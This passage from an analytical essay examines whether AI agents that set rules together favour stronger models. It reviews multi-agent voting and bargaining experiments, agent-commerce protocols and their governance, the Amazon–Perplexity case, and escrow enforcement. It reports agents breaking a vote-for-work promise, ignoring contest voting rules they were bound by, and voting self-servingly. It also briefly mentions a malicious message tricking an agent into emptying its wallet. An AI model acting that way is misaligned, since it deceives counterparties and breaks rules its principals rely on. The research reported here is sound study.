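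Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs for each model and setting. In one setting, a full lake has a capacity of 100 and can supply 50 units a round, while the five agents need 35. With self-government, the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved in 30 of 40 runs (75.0%), compared with 21 of 40 (52.5%) without it. The p-value is .035 for this result alone but .211 after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the improvement could be chance.

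In the harshest setting, the lake's capacity fell to 56. It could then supply 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. No group avoided starvation without laws, and only one in 40 did with them.

The agents did propose the obvious remedy, which was to expel members. Across all settings, 16.9% of their 2,171 proposals would have expelled someone named on the ballot, but only 1.6% of those passed. In the harshest setting, agents voted for such bills 6% of the time when they would be expelled themselves and 18% of the time when they would be spared. Many of the bills were also drastic, as 91 of 118 would have expelled two or more members even though a well-kept lake could feed four.

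### Self-interest and the form of the ballot

Agents usually wrote their expulsion laws without naming a target. A law might expel whoever has the smallest savings, for instance. A preview then showed the agent that wrote the law whom it would expel. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bill 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency, though not all as strongly.

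This resembles Buchanan and Tullock's argument that people will choose more impartial rules when they cannot tell whom a rule will hurt. To test how much the preview mattered, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and asked agents to vote on altered versions of it. Agents cast 8% of votes in favour when the law took effect at once and the ballot named the victim, but 55% when the same removal would happen only in a later round, so that the ballot showed no effects.

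With the delayed version, agents approved a law that would remove them as readily as one that would remove another agent. When Rehm added a line naming the future victim, overall approval fell to 33%, and the gap in approval between removing another agent and removing oneself rose to 37 percentage points. Not knowing their own position made the agents impartial here, but it also made them willing to approve a harsh law they would otherwise have rejected.

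Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they gave their reasons, so ignorance of the law's content doesn't explain the result. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80% mentioned the removal, but the delayed version still got 35% approval, compared with 4% for the immediate one.

Agenda power is control over which proposals others vote on, in what order and in what form. Rehm's experiment, which concerns the form, suggests that whoever designs the ballot can decide a close vote without voting or changing the law. For example, a booking platform might propose a 600-dirham deposit for any hotel whose bookings drop below 100 a month, with a preview that shows only the rule's effects for the current month. In high season, the preview would be blank for every hotel. A guesthouse's agent might vote for the rule in August, and the guesthouse might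 then owe the deposit in January.

The test does not show that agents exploit ballots in this way on their own initiative, because Rehm chose the form of the ballot. In the ordinary runs, expulsion bills with a delayed effect passed more than four times as often as those that named a victim, but an agent could have written a delayed bill because it wanted the rule to apply only in an emergency.

The agents' self-interest also depended heavily on their instructions. In the harshest setting, 91% of votes accepted the voter's own removal when Rehm added a note about duty to the community, but only 2.5% did when the note was about pursuing one's own interest. An agent that bargains for a company will probably have instructions closer to the second note, but with the company's interest in place of its own. Companies could therefore steer how their agents vote on rules, just as they steer how the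 agents bargain.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment could not test whether strong agents outvote or outwit weak ones. Rehm did measure how evenly the agents shared the catch, using the Gini coefficient on a scale from 0 (every agent catches the same amount) to 100 (one agent catches everything). When the lake was full, the coefficient was 7.9 without self-government and 4.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

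In the harshest setting, two changes each raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but affected equality differently. When the agents could reason at length before acting, they expelled members in all 11 successful runs, and the Gini coefficient doubled from 8.7 to 17.4. When the treasury instead began with 100 units, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, and the coefficient was 9.3. Whether these equal agents treated each other equally seems to have depended more on scarcity than on lawmaking.

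Rehm also let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Survival rose to only 15%, not a significant improvement, and the Gini coefficient was 11.2. The software prevented any law from removing this dictator, a protection the agents had not chosen and could not repeal.

### Whose rules win a vote

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten different models wrote rules together. The models read short legal dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every model proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The model whose rule won got 10 points, and a tie was worth 5.

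Of 120 rounds, 90 produced a winner. If the models had been equally persuasive, each would have won about nine. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. These differences are far too large to be chance, so some agents clearly have more influence over rules than others. But this influence doesn't closely follow general capability, because Llama 2 did far better than its successor, Llama 3. Llama 3 won only once even though it voted for itself in 44% of rounds, more than any other model.

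A winning rule in *NomicLaw* earned its author 10 points, whether it was generous or harsh, and had no further effect. No agent had a business that the rule could help, so the experiment measures influence without showing how a model would use it. A model that wins a debate about self-driving cars might also persuade a guesthouse to accept a poor protocol, or it might just write clearer rules.

### Choosing an institution or an officeholder

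Two other experiments gave agents a narrower choice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose between two ready-made groups before each round. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's common pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other.

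Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with rewards and punishments 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini chose it 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. Llama's agents earned 46.8 tokens a round, while o1-mini's earned 39.8. If reasoning ability counts as strength, the stronger agents chose rules that left them poorer. However, o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with rewards and punishments and earned only 41.5, so joining that group did not guarantee high earnings.

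Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models cooperate less. Results from *CoopEval* suggest this difference may have faded, because the newer models in its tests defected with or without reasoning. The groups in the earlier experiment also appear to have contained copies of a single model, so the payoffs show how well copies of each model govern themselves, not what happens when a patient cooperator and a free-rider have to choose an institution together.

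Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what happens when a rule gives one agent power over the others. Six identical agents lived for up to 25 simulated days in a world with three paid tasks a day, and they needed the pay to keep going. They held elections under a procedure the researchers had set. In half of the 12 main worlds, the winner assigned the tasks. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and software assigned them at random.

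Giving elected agents real power over the work raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure combined inequality in tasks with inequality in energy, the currency in which the agents were paid. The effect was 0.122 in worlds run on GPT and 0.047 in those run on DeepSeek. The elected agents gave themselves more of the work. Since all the agents began as equals, their advantage came from holding office, not from having a better model.

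This rule still might not count as biased, because part of the extra inequality may be a side effect of a better-run market. Worlds with a powerful officeholder had 2.7 fewer days on which tasks went unassigned, and the longest period any agent spent without work was 1.5 days shorter. A fair test would compare this rule with another that also gets the work assigned, such as a rota.

Some agents tried to trade votes for work. One agent promised another a task in return for its support, won the election and gave the tasks to three others. It later admitted breaking its promise. In the six worlds where the office had real power, Zhang and Shang counted ten promises of work and three completed exchanges of a vote for a task. An agent with more to offer could presumably buy more votes, but the experiment did not test this because GPT and DeepSeek never shared a world.

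### What a direct test would look like

The bias claim is about unequal agents that write rules together and are then affected by the results. Each of these experiments lacks at least one of these conditions.

| Experiment | What the agents decided | Did different models decide together? | What the researchers measured about shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | Contracts and mediators | Yes, in every combination | Payoffs for each model, but not by whose proposal won |
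| Rehm's fishery | Binding laws | No | Inequality between copies of one model |
| *NomicLaw* | Rules with no effect | Yes, ten models | Nothing beyond points for winning |
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | Which ready-made group to join | Apparently not | Payoffs for each model |
| *AI Agent Economics* | Who holds an office | No | Inequality in work and energy |

*CoopEval* comes closest to testing whether self-set rules favour stronger models, and its data may already provide part of the answer. Tewolde and colleagues broke ties at random, so chance sometimes decided whether a strong model's contract or a weak model's applied. Comparing the strong model's payoffs in the two cases would show how much it gains from having its own contract chosen. The gain might well be small, though, because the contracts could not name a player.

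A full test needs protocols that divide a surplus differently. Researchers could use the hotel booking and pair a strong agent with a weak one, with each as the buyer half of the time. They would first impose each protocol many times and record the strong agent's share of the surplus. They would then let the same pairs negotiate over which protocol to use before they trade.

| Protocol | Strong agent's share when imposed | How often the pair chooses it |
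|---|---|---|
| Strong agent makes the first offer | 58% | 60% |
| Both reveal their prices at once | 52% | 30% |
| Weak agent makes the first offer | 46% | 10% |

If the researchers picked protocols at random, the strong agent would average 52%. With the protocols that the pairs chose, it should average 0.6 × 58 + 0.3 × 52 + 0.1 × 46, or 55%. In general, the advantage from choosing the rules is

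Σ (*q* − *r*) × *s*

where *s* is the strong agent's share under an imposed protocol, *q* is how often the pair chooses that protocol, *r* is how often it would come up under the neutral baseline, and the sum runs over all the protocols. Here the advantage is 3 points. The other 2 points of the strong agent's lead over an even split come from playing better under given rules. The bias claim concerns only the 3 points.

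The strong agent's actual share in the second stage may differ from the predicted 55%. If it is 53%, the weak agent probably won something back, perhaps by accepting the protocol in return for a better price. Such a price concession would be a small version of the payments Coase had in mind.

The researchers would also have to record the total surplus, because the weak agent could get more money from a smaller share if the pairs choose more efficient protocols.

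According to the four-premise argument, the party with the better fallback gets the rules it wants, whichever model it uses. The test should therefore vary fallbacks as well as models, and include pairs in which the party with the weaker model has the better fallback. For example, a hotel might use the weaker model but have other guests waiting for rooms. If the rules favour the hotel, a better model alone would not protect its customers.

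Only some versions should give the agents the results of the first stage, since Chupilkin's results suggest that agents may misjudge which protocol suits them. If strong agents gain from choosing the rules only when they have the first-stage results, publishing those results for everyone might remove much of the advantage. Other versions could vary who drafts the proposals and how much of their effects the preview shows, since both affected or could have affected the outcome in Rehm's fishery.

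A further control would offer protocols that differ only in something harmless, such as the order of the fields in a message. If a strong agent wins arguments over field order as often as it wins the important ones, it is simply persuasive, as DeepSeek-R1 was in *NomicLaw*. If it gives way on field order but holds out over who makes the first offer, it is using its influence to get a larger share.

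Such a test is feasible. If the strong agent's share varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,100 negotiations with chosen protocols and as many with random ones (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000. It would be harder to test enough pairs of models to learn much about the market, because Liang and Xu found that a model's results depended heavily on which company had built its opponent.

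## Who writes the protocols for agent commerce

In experiments, agents have written contracts and laws for each other. In ordinary commerce, people at technology and payment companies write the protocols, and agents follow them. These are the main ones:

| Protocol | What it standardises | Who started it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | How an agent connects to tools and data | Anthropic |
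| Agent2Agent (A2A) | How agents find each other and hand over work | Google |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proof that a person authorised an agent's purchase | Google |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | How an agent reads catalogues and places orders with different sellers | Google |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Checkout between an agent and a merchant | OpenAI and Stripe |
| x402 | Payments by software for online data and services | Coinbase |
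| Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy | How a customer's agent identifies itself to a business and what it may do there | Meta and Sierra |

Stripe processes payments, Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency exchange, and Sierra sells AI for customer service. Most of the protocols cover different steps, so a single purchase could involve several of them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

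Each of these companies could gain from a protocol that steers trade its way. Stripe, for example, earns fees on payments. But a protocol is not biased just because a large company wrote it.

### Agent2Agent

A2A covers communication between a client, which requests a task, and a remote agent, which performs it. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, the remote agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.

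Suppose a travel agency's agent wants a room at a guesthouse. It fetches the card from a standard address on the guesthouse's website, logs in and sends a message. The guesthouse's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has a number and a status such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". If the guesthouse's agent needs to know whether the guest would share a bathroom, it sets the status to "input required" and pauses the task until it gets a reply. It returns the result as a file or structured data.

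The client sees only what the remote agent returns, not its reasoning or memory, so the guesthouse can use A2A without revealing its lowest price. A2A also does not specify who names the first price or how many counter-offers each side may make, so on its own it seems unlikely to shift much of the surplus to either side.

### Signed mandates

AP2 deals with a different problem, which is how a seller or bank can know that a person authorised an agent to buy. It relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital contracts. IBM describes two ways to use them. If a shopper is present, her request for white shoes becomes an intent mandate. The agent finds a pair, and she approves it by signing a cart mandate, which fixes the exact item and price. If she is not present, the intent mandate also contains her price limit, timing and other conditions, and the agent produces the cart mandate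 for her once it finds something that meets them all.

Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal* describes a third document, the payment mandate, which shows card networks and banks that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The article also notes that AP2 does not standardise how agents negotiate a price, exchange concessions or end a negotiation.

A signed price limit creates a risk for the buyer. The traveller in the earlier hotel booking would have paid up to 660 dirhams but got the room for 600. If the hotel's agent could read the 660 limit in her mandate before making its final offer, it could ask for 655 and expect her agent to accept. Her gain would fall from 60 dirhams to 5, even though the agents and their limits were the same.

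A protocol that required this disclosure would be biased towards sellers if a less revealing check worked equally well, and such a check probably would. For example, a payment company could compare the final price with the mandate and tell the hotel only that the traveller had authorised that price.

The procedure Agents Unleashed proposes for filling AP2's gap shows how easily this bias could arise. Before the seller makes an offer, the buyer's side discloses its limits and proof of its authority. The seller reveals which terms are negotiable and within what ranges, but keeps its pricing rules private. The article treats the buyer's preferences as sensitive, but lists her maximum total cost among the facts that other parties should be able to verify.

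### Checkout inside a chatbot

OpenAI and Stripe introduced ACP in September 2025 together with Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers within ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), and the company expected over a million Shopify merchants to join soon.

In the payment process described in OpenAI's *Key concepts*, once the shopper has chosen something, OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The request goes to the merchant's payment company, which sends back a token, a code that stands in for the card. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant, and the merchant completes the sale.

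This design avoids the problem with the price limit because OpenAI bases the maximum on what the shopper has already selected. The merchant finds out what her basket costs but not the most she would have paid.

The merchant, not OpenAI, is the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller. Stripe, as quoted by Eco, tells merchants that they keep control over which products they sell and how they present them. But First Pier's *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)* says that a shop inside a chat is reduced to pictures, descriptions and a price, and that the merchant loses its suggested bundles and the emails that remind people of an abandoned basket. First Pier expects this to matter more for brands that depend on the experience of their own shop than for commodity goods. Some of those techniques exist to make customers spend more, so shoppers may benefit from losing them.

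### Other ways to order and pay

UCP does some of the same work as ACP. @IT's *MCP、A2A、UCP、AP2……乱立するAIプロトコル、どこでどう使うべき？* gives the example of a restaurant's agent that orders from several suppliers. Without a shared protocol, someone would have to connect the agent to each supplier's checkout separately. With UCP, the agent finds each catalogue at a standard address and orders the same way every time. UCP can also carry AP2's mandates.

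x402 suits much smaller purchases. A server that receives a request for some data can reply with a price, and the agent pays in digital currency before it receives the data. The server's owner names the price, much as sellers do under posted offers.

Poppy, which Meta and Sierra announced in October 2026, covers more of the relationship between a customer and a company. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes a session as starting on the company's website. The customer's agent can begin as a guest, which may be enough to ask whether a product is in stock. It needs her permission to enter her account, and she decides whether it may only read or also make changes. The company limits what agents may do and chooses whether they use its ordinary web pages, a software interface or a conversation with the company's own agent.

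The choice of route could affect bargaining. In the message-format game, each party wanted the format that suited its own model, and neither had the right to decide. Poppy lets the business decide. A hotel chain with a strong model could send customers' agents to a conversation, and a guesthouse with a weak one to a booking page. If the format changes the price, Poppy would favour businesses over customers, whichever side has the better agent.

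The effect may well be small, since removing free language did not consistently help either side in Liang and Xu's experiment. The Paypers' example conversation is about a warranty claim, not a price.

### Who votes on A2A

In June 2025 Google transferred A2A to a new project at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists the other companies involved as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow.

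The Agent2Agent project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* puts a committee of eight companies in charge. These are the seven founders and IBM, whose own agent protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. Each company appoints one employee, who has one vote. Four members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides most questions, so three companies could carry a vote if only four attended. A vote held online, without a meeting, needs five of the eight.

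Anyone may contribute code or text, and the committee intends to open its meetings to the public. But only the committee can promote a contributor to maintainer, the role needed to change the official files. It reserves no seat for merchants or consumers. Amazon Web Services belongs to one of the world's largest retailers, but small sellers such as guesthouses could not expect it to represent them.

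The eight seats are meant for a start-up phase. The committee will decide what replaces them, and may introduce elections. The default date for the change is late December 2026, 18 months after the project began. In Ostrom's terms, choosing the replacement is a constitutional decision because it determines who will make later rules. The existing members could open the committee to merchants but are not required to.

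A2A moved again in August 2026, from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that specialises in agent software. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025. Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Shopify.

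A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) adds that A2A's partners include direct competitors, who would not stay together if one of them were in control. This is a good reason to expect that Google cannot shape A2A to Microsoft's disadvantage, but a weaker reason to expect that eight large companies will protect a small seller such as a guesthouse, since they may share interests that small sellers do not.

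Even so, the committee's membership does not make A2A biased, because the format leaves the price and the order of offers to others, and a small business can use it without paying for a licence. The risk of bias would be greater if the committee began to write market rules, such as a limit on counter-offers.

Small merchants could still have some influence without a vote if they organise, as Büthe and Mattli's work on product standards suggests. An association of guesthouses could send a programmer to A2A's meetings with a proposal, which a single guesthouse probably could not afford to do.

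### Who decides on the other protocols

OpenAI and Stripe have kept more control over ACP. Its project documents list the two companies as founding maintainers who govern it jointly. Outsiders can submit changes after signing a contributor agreement, but major changes need a formal proposal. xpay's *ACP* lists Meta as a third founding maintainer, although other descriptions name only OpenAI and Stripe. Anglera says ACP is still in beta and describes a neutral foundation as a possible later step.

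A merchant that dislikes a rule in ACP has two or three maintainers to persuade and no vote. If OpenAI and Stripe decided that only payment companies that passed a costly test could issue tokens, merchants might pay higher fees and customers higher prices. Under the fixed-agent test, this requirement would be biased if a cheaper one prevented as much fraud. ACP's governance makes such a rule easier to adopt, but that is not evidence that the maintainers have adopted one.

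Google has passed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its passwordless login standards. This gives formal control of the specification to a membership body, where Google has to work with other companies. Membership still takes time and money, so the change probably helps banks and card networks more than it helps small shops.

Poppy is at an earlier stage. Its partners planned to publish a first version and then hold design workshops with interested parties. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined as design partners. Shopify and Walmart are also among the partners, so large sellers and a company that serves many small ones can shape the protocol before it is widely used. The workshops may be consumer groups' easiest chance to do the same, because nobody has yet built a business around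 the protocol's defaults.

### What companies control outside the text

Anyone can write software that follows an open specification, but that software may still be hard to find or unable to take payments. Those who run directories, apps and payment services hold much of the power in agent commerce because the specifications leave important decisions to them.

How agents find each other is one of these decisions. A2A gives a standard address for an agent card, but an agent must already know the guesthouse's website to use it. Rijo notes that A2A does not define a standard way to connect to a registry. A travel agency's agent that doesn't know the website therefore needs a directory, and the directory's owner decides whom to list and in what order. Li and colleagues found that shopping agents may stop at the first page, so a guesthouse listed on a later page could get no bookings even if its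 agent card is perfect.

The Linux Foundation's plans for A2A include work on registries. A shared registry could help small sellers, especially if anyone could search it and agents could sort the results themselves.

OpenAI has more direct control over discovery. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's website invites any business to use the specification, but asks merchants to apply separately to take part in Instant Checkout. A merchant can comply fully with the protocol and still depend on OpenAI's approval to reach shoppers in ChatGPT.

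Default permissions are less visible. AP2 lets a shopper set a price limit and other conditions in her intent mandate, but somebody else designs the screen where she sets them. If an app filled in a limit 20% above the listed price, shoppers who kept the default would give their agents room to overpay, and a seller who knew the default could estimate by how much. Asking each shopper for her own limit would take a few seconds longer.

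Certification can also keep sellers out. A platform could accept signatures on A2A's agent cards from only a few issuers, and those issuers could charge what they liked. In ACP, the seller's payment company has to support the protocol's method of delegating payment. Stripe was the first to support it, and OpenAI has said that others will follow.

Merchants that store their own card data can connect to OpenAI directly if they meet the card industry's requirements for its top tier, which mainly covers very large sellers. A small shop has to go through a compatible payment company. Card data is dangerous to hold, so there is a good security reason for the difference. If more payment companies become compatible, competition between them should hold down the shop's fees.

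Finally, the company that supplies an agent may see much more of a purchase than the seller. In an ACP purchase, OpenAI can see the conversation in which the shopper compared products and mentioned a deadline, while the merchant receives an order. When Meta's agent Muse browses a shop, the shop's computers record what looks like an ordinary visit by the customer. Meta has disclosed that how people use Muse can influence the ads they see, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

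Such records are valuable in later bargaining. A company that knows what thousands of travellers compared before they booked could advise its own agents on when to hold out for a better offer, or charge hotels for the information. It could also use the records to protect customers from poor deals. The specifications do not determine how the company will use them.

### Amazon and outside shopping agents

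A large platform can refuse to admit agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can enter a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon argued that the assistant did so covertly and put customers' security at risk. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see". In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon.

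The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The decision depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, those servers never contacted Amazon's.

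The federal law against hacking applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the shopper, not the assistant, was accessing Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason. Civil liberties organisations, including the Knight First Amendment Institute, had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the two laws.

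The court refused on 10 September to reconsider its August ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice". But the court decided only whether Amazon could keep the temporary ban while the case went on. It did not give agents a general right to enter shops, and Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

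Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The case is still open. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that a judge had thrown out part of the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads.

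Amazon's terms bind the shopper, who accepted them when she opened her account, but not Meta. Amazon also publishes a file asking 99 named agents and crawlers, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to stay off its entire site. The file cannot force them to comply. It does not list Muse, and Meta has not published a name that Amazon could use to list it.

Amazon's position is partly reasonable. It wants outside agents to identify themselves and respect a shop's decision not to take part, and it compares these agents to delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. It also says Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a customer may find it harder to detect fraud, and PYMNTS found that only 23% of merchants can clearly identify traffic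 from AI.

Amazon also has its own agents. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* mentions Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, and reports that Amazon says its agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon is asking Meta for much the same treatment that it says it gives others. But a small brand that opts out barely affects Amazon, whereas Muse becomes much less useful to shoppers if it cannot access the largest online shop.

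The fixed-agent test would compare Amazon's rule with one that admits any agent that identifies itself and handles passwords safely. If fraud stayed the same and shoppers paid less, Amazon's stricter rule would be biased towards Amazon. Shoppers might not pay less, because an outside agent could be misled by the same sponsored listings that misled agents in Li and colleagues' tests. A shopper can also let her agent compare prices elsewhere and then buy from Amazon by hand, which takes some time but costs her little money.

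Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace may have more at stake. If shoppers increasingly buy through agents that Amazon turns away, these sellers will lose orders because of a rule they did not choose. A seller could also list its goods on a marketplace that admits the agents, but that would help only if enough shoppers used it.

### How free others are to leave

Adoption figures give very different impressions of how much power A2A's owners have. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, up from about 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 for AP2. A2A also has large users outside the United States. Huawei uses it between its phone assistant and the apps on its phones, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to such assistants. Yet in November 2026 Rijo found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used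 A2A. An organisation can support a protocol by joining a list of partners, long before any of its sales depend on the protocol. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Interoperability Gets a Neutral Home at Last* (2026) likewise says that a foundation's membership numbers are a poor guide to working products.

If so few AI firms use A2A, a merchant that dislikes it can probably do without it for now. That could change quickly if the large cloud companies, which already offer it to their customers, made it the default.

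The licences also limit what the founders can demand. A2A and ACP use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell software based on them without paying. AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* argues that free adoption of MCP and A2A left their creators with no authority over how others use them. Writing MCP gave Anthropic little control over the rivals that use it. In September 2026 three of them, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba, each launched a platform for business agents that uses MCP, and Huawei's runs on its own chips.

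A licence is less useful to a merchant that wants to reach a particular group of shoppers. Merchants could copy ACP and rewrite any rule they disliked, but the copy would not give them access to ChatGPT's users. The founders' interests protect merchants to some extent. A checkout protocol is of little use to OpenAI if shops refuse to join, so OpenAI has a reason to leave them in charge of their products and customers. No small shop has that leverage alone, but a company like Shopify can threaten to keep a million of them away. Shopify's interests differ somewhat from its merchants', since it charges them for its services.

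Rival protocols also protect merchants, because a shop that can take orders through both ACP and UCP can favour whichever costs it less. An essay on the Agentic AI Foundation's website argues that companies should compete on their products and keep the shared layer from becoming a "toll road".

The companies may soon have fewer protocols to choose from. Rival AI companies are reportedly working together on common protocols for agents (PYMNTS, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). A shared protocol would spare a guesthouse the expense of connecting to several. But the guesthouse could no longer threaten to use a competing one, so a vote on the shared protocol would be worth more than it is today.

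## How agreed rules are enforced

A vote on a shared protocol matters only if the companies that lose it follow the result. Likewise, a rule that two agents agree on before a deal matters only if both follow it. Software can enforce a rule by holding the money, other traders can refuse to deal with a cheat, and a court or arbitrator can order the principal to pay. Any of these may work against a small business such as a guesthouse but fail against a large one such as a hotel chain.

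A contest in February 2026 gives an idea of how agents treat rules that nothing stops them from breaking. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, offered $30,000 in prizes for projects that AI agents submitted on Moltbook, a social network for agents. According to Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026), each agent also had to vote for five other projects. Many agents with leading projects did not, though some voted for themselves. A few of these projects would have won if their agents had followed all the rules. Circle was able to enforce the rules against these strong entrants because it controlled the prize money.

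### A room paid for through escrow

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. The third party can be a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and moves money when certain conditions hold. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a system of this kind for purchases that the seller delivers later and may have to refund. For the earlier hotel booking, it would work roughly like this:

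1. The traveller gives her agent a digital wallet with a spending limit of 660 dirhams, which the blockchain enforces.
2. The agent chooses the room at 600 dirhams and signs an authorisation.
3. The operator, a company that runs the system, passes the authorisation to the smart contract, which takes 600 dirhams from the wallet and holds it.
4. The operator looks for evidence that the hotel provided the room.
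5. If it finds this evidence, it tells the contract to pay the hotel. Otherwise it tells the contract to return the money.
6. If the system has an arbiter, the traveller can challenge the result within a set period.

The hotel's own booking system determines whether the hotel provided the room and how much the traveller can get back. If the hotel gives her room to someone else but a clerk marks the booking as completed, the contract pays the hotel, as its code requires. An arbiter is optional in this design, and without one she would have to look for help elsewhere.

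The code treats a hotel chain and a guesthouse alike, since neither can take the money early. But it favours sellers over buyers, because sellers control the evidence. If the guest decided instead, a dishonest one could deny that she had stayed. Records from an independent door lock might be fairer to both, although they would not show whether the room was clean.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) makes a stronger case for code, arguing that a smart contract should serve as the agreement, the escrow holder and the court because nobody can sue an agent. In its example, one agent hires another to run a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof of the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment. This works well for computations, but there is no such proof that a hotel room was provided. The paper also overlooks the agent's principal, whom a court can often reach.

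Escrow can pay out only the money deposited in it. If the lost room makes the traveller miss a meeting worth 3,000 dirhams, the contract can still return only 600. A powerful company may also refuse to use escrow. A large retailer that pays its suppliers 60 days after delivery has little reason to lock up the money in advance, and a supplier that needs the order will probably agree to go without escrow.

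### The escrow protocol on Moltbook

On 7 February 2026 a Moltbook account proposed an "Agent Escrow Protocol" for cases in which one agent pays another and gets nothing in return. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the post. A smart contract holds the payment, and if the agents disagree, neutral arbitrators who have put up collateral decide how to split it. A separate program limits each agent's spending, so that a malicious message cannot trick the agent into emptying its wallet.

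The collateral gives arbitrators a financial reason to refuse a bribe only if the bribe is smaller than the amount they would lose. If an arbitrator would lose $1,000 for a corrupt ruling, a company with $50,000 at stake could profitably offer a $2,000 bribe, but a guesthouse in a dispute over one room could not. Requiring more collateral would make bribery more expensive, but fewer people could afford to be arbitrators.

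It is doubtful how much of the post was an agent's own work. Dube and colleagues analysed 361,605 Moltbook posts and inspected the software most of the agents run on. They concluded that what an agent writes depends mainly on its identity files, its instructions and the text in front of it. The post was apparently an entry in Circle's contest, so a person had a financial reason to ask for it. Circle saw signs of human involvement in the contest, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* describes a security flaw that let anyone post under an agent's name. The post is therefore weak evidence that agents would set up courts on their own, though none of this proves that a person wrote the proposal.

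### Eight ways to police a market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared kinds of enforcement in a simulated market. Each of 18 agents produced one of three goods and benefited only from consuming the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of a good it needed. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. All 18 ran on the model DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximise their own points.

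The market ran for 200 rounds under each arrangement. Ng and Shen added four saboteurs after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. These were simple programs that always cheated. The table gives the average total for honest agents.

| Arrangement | What happens to cheats | Points |
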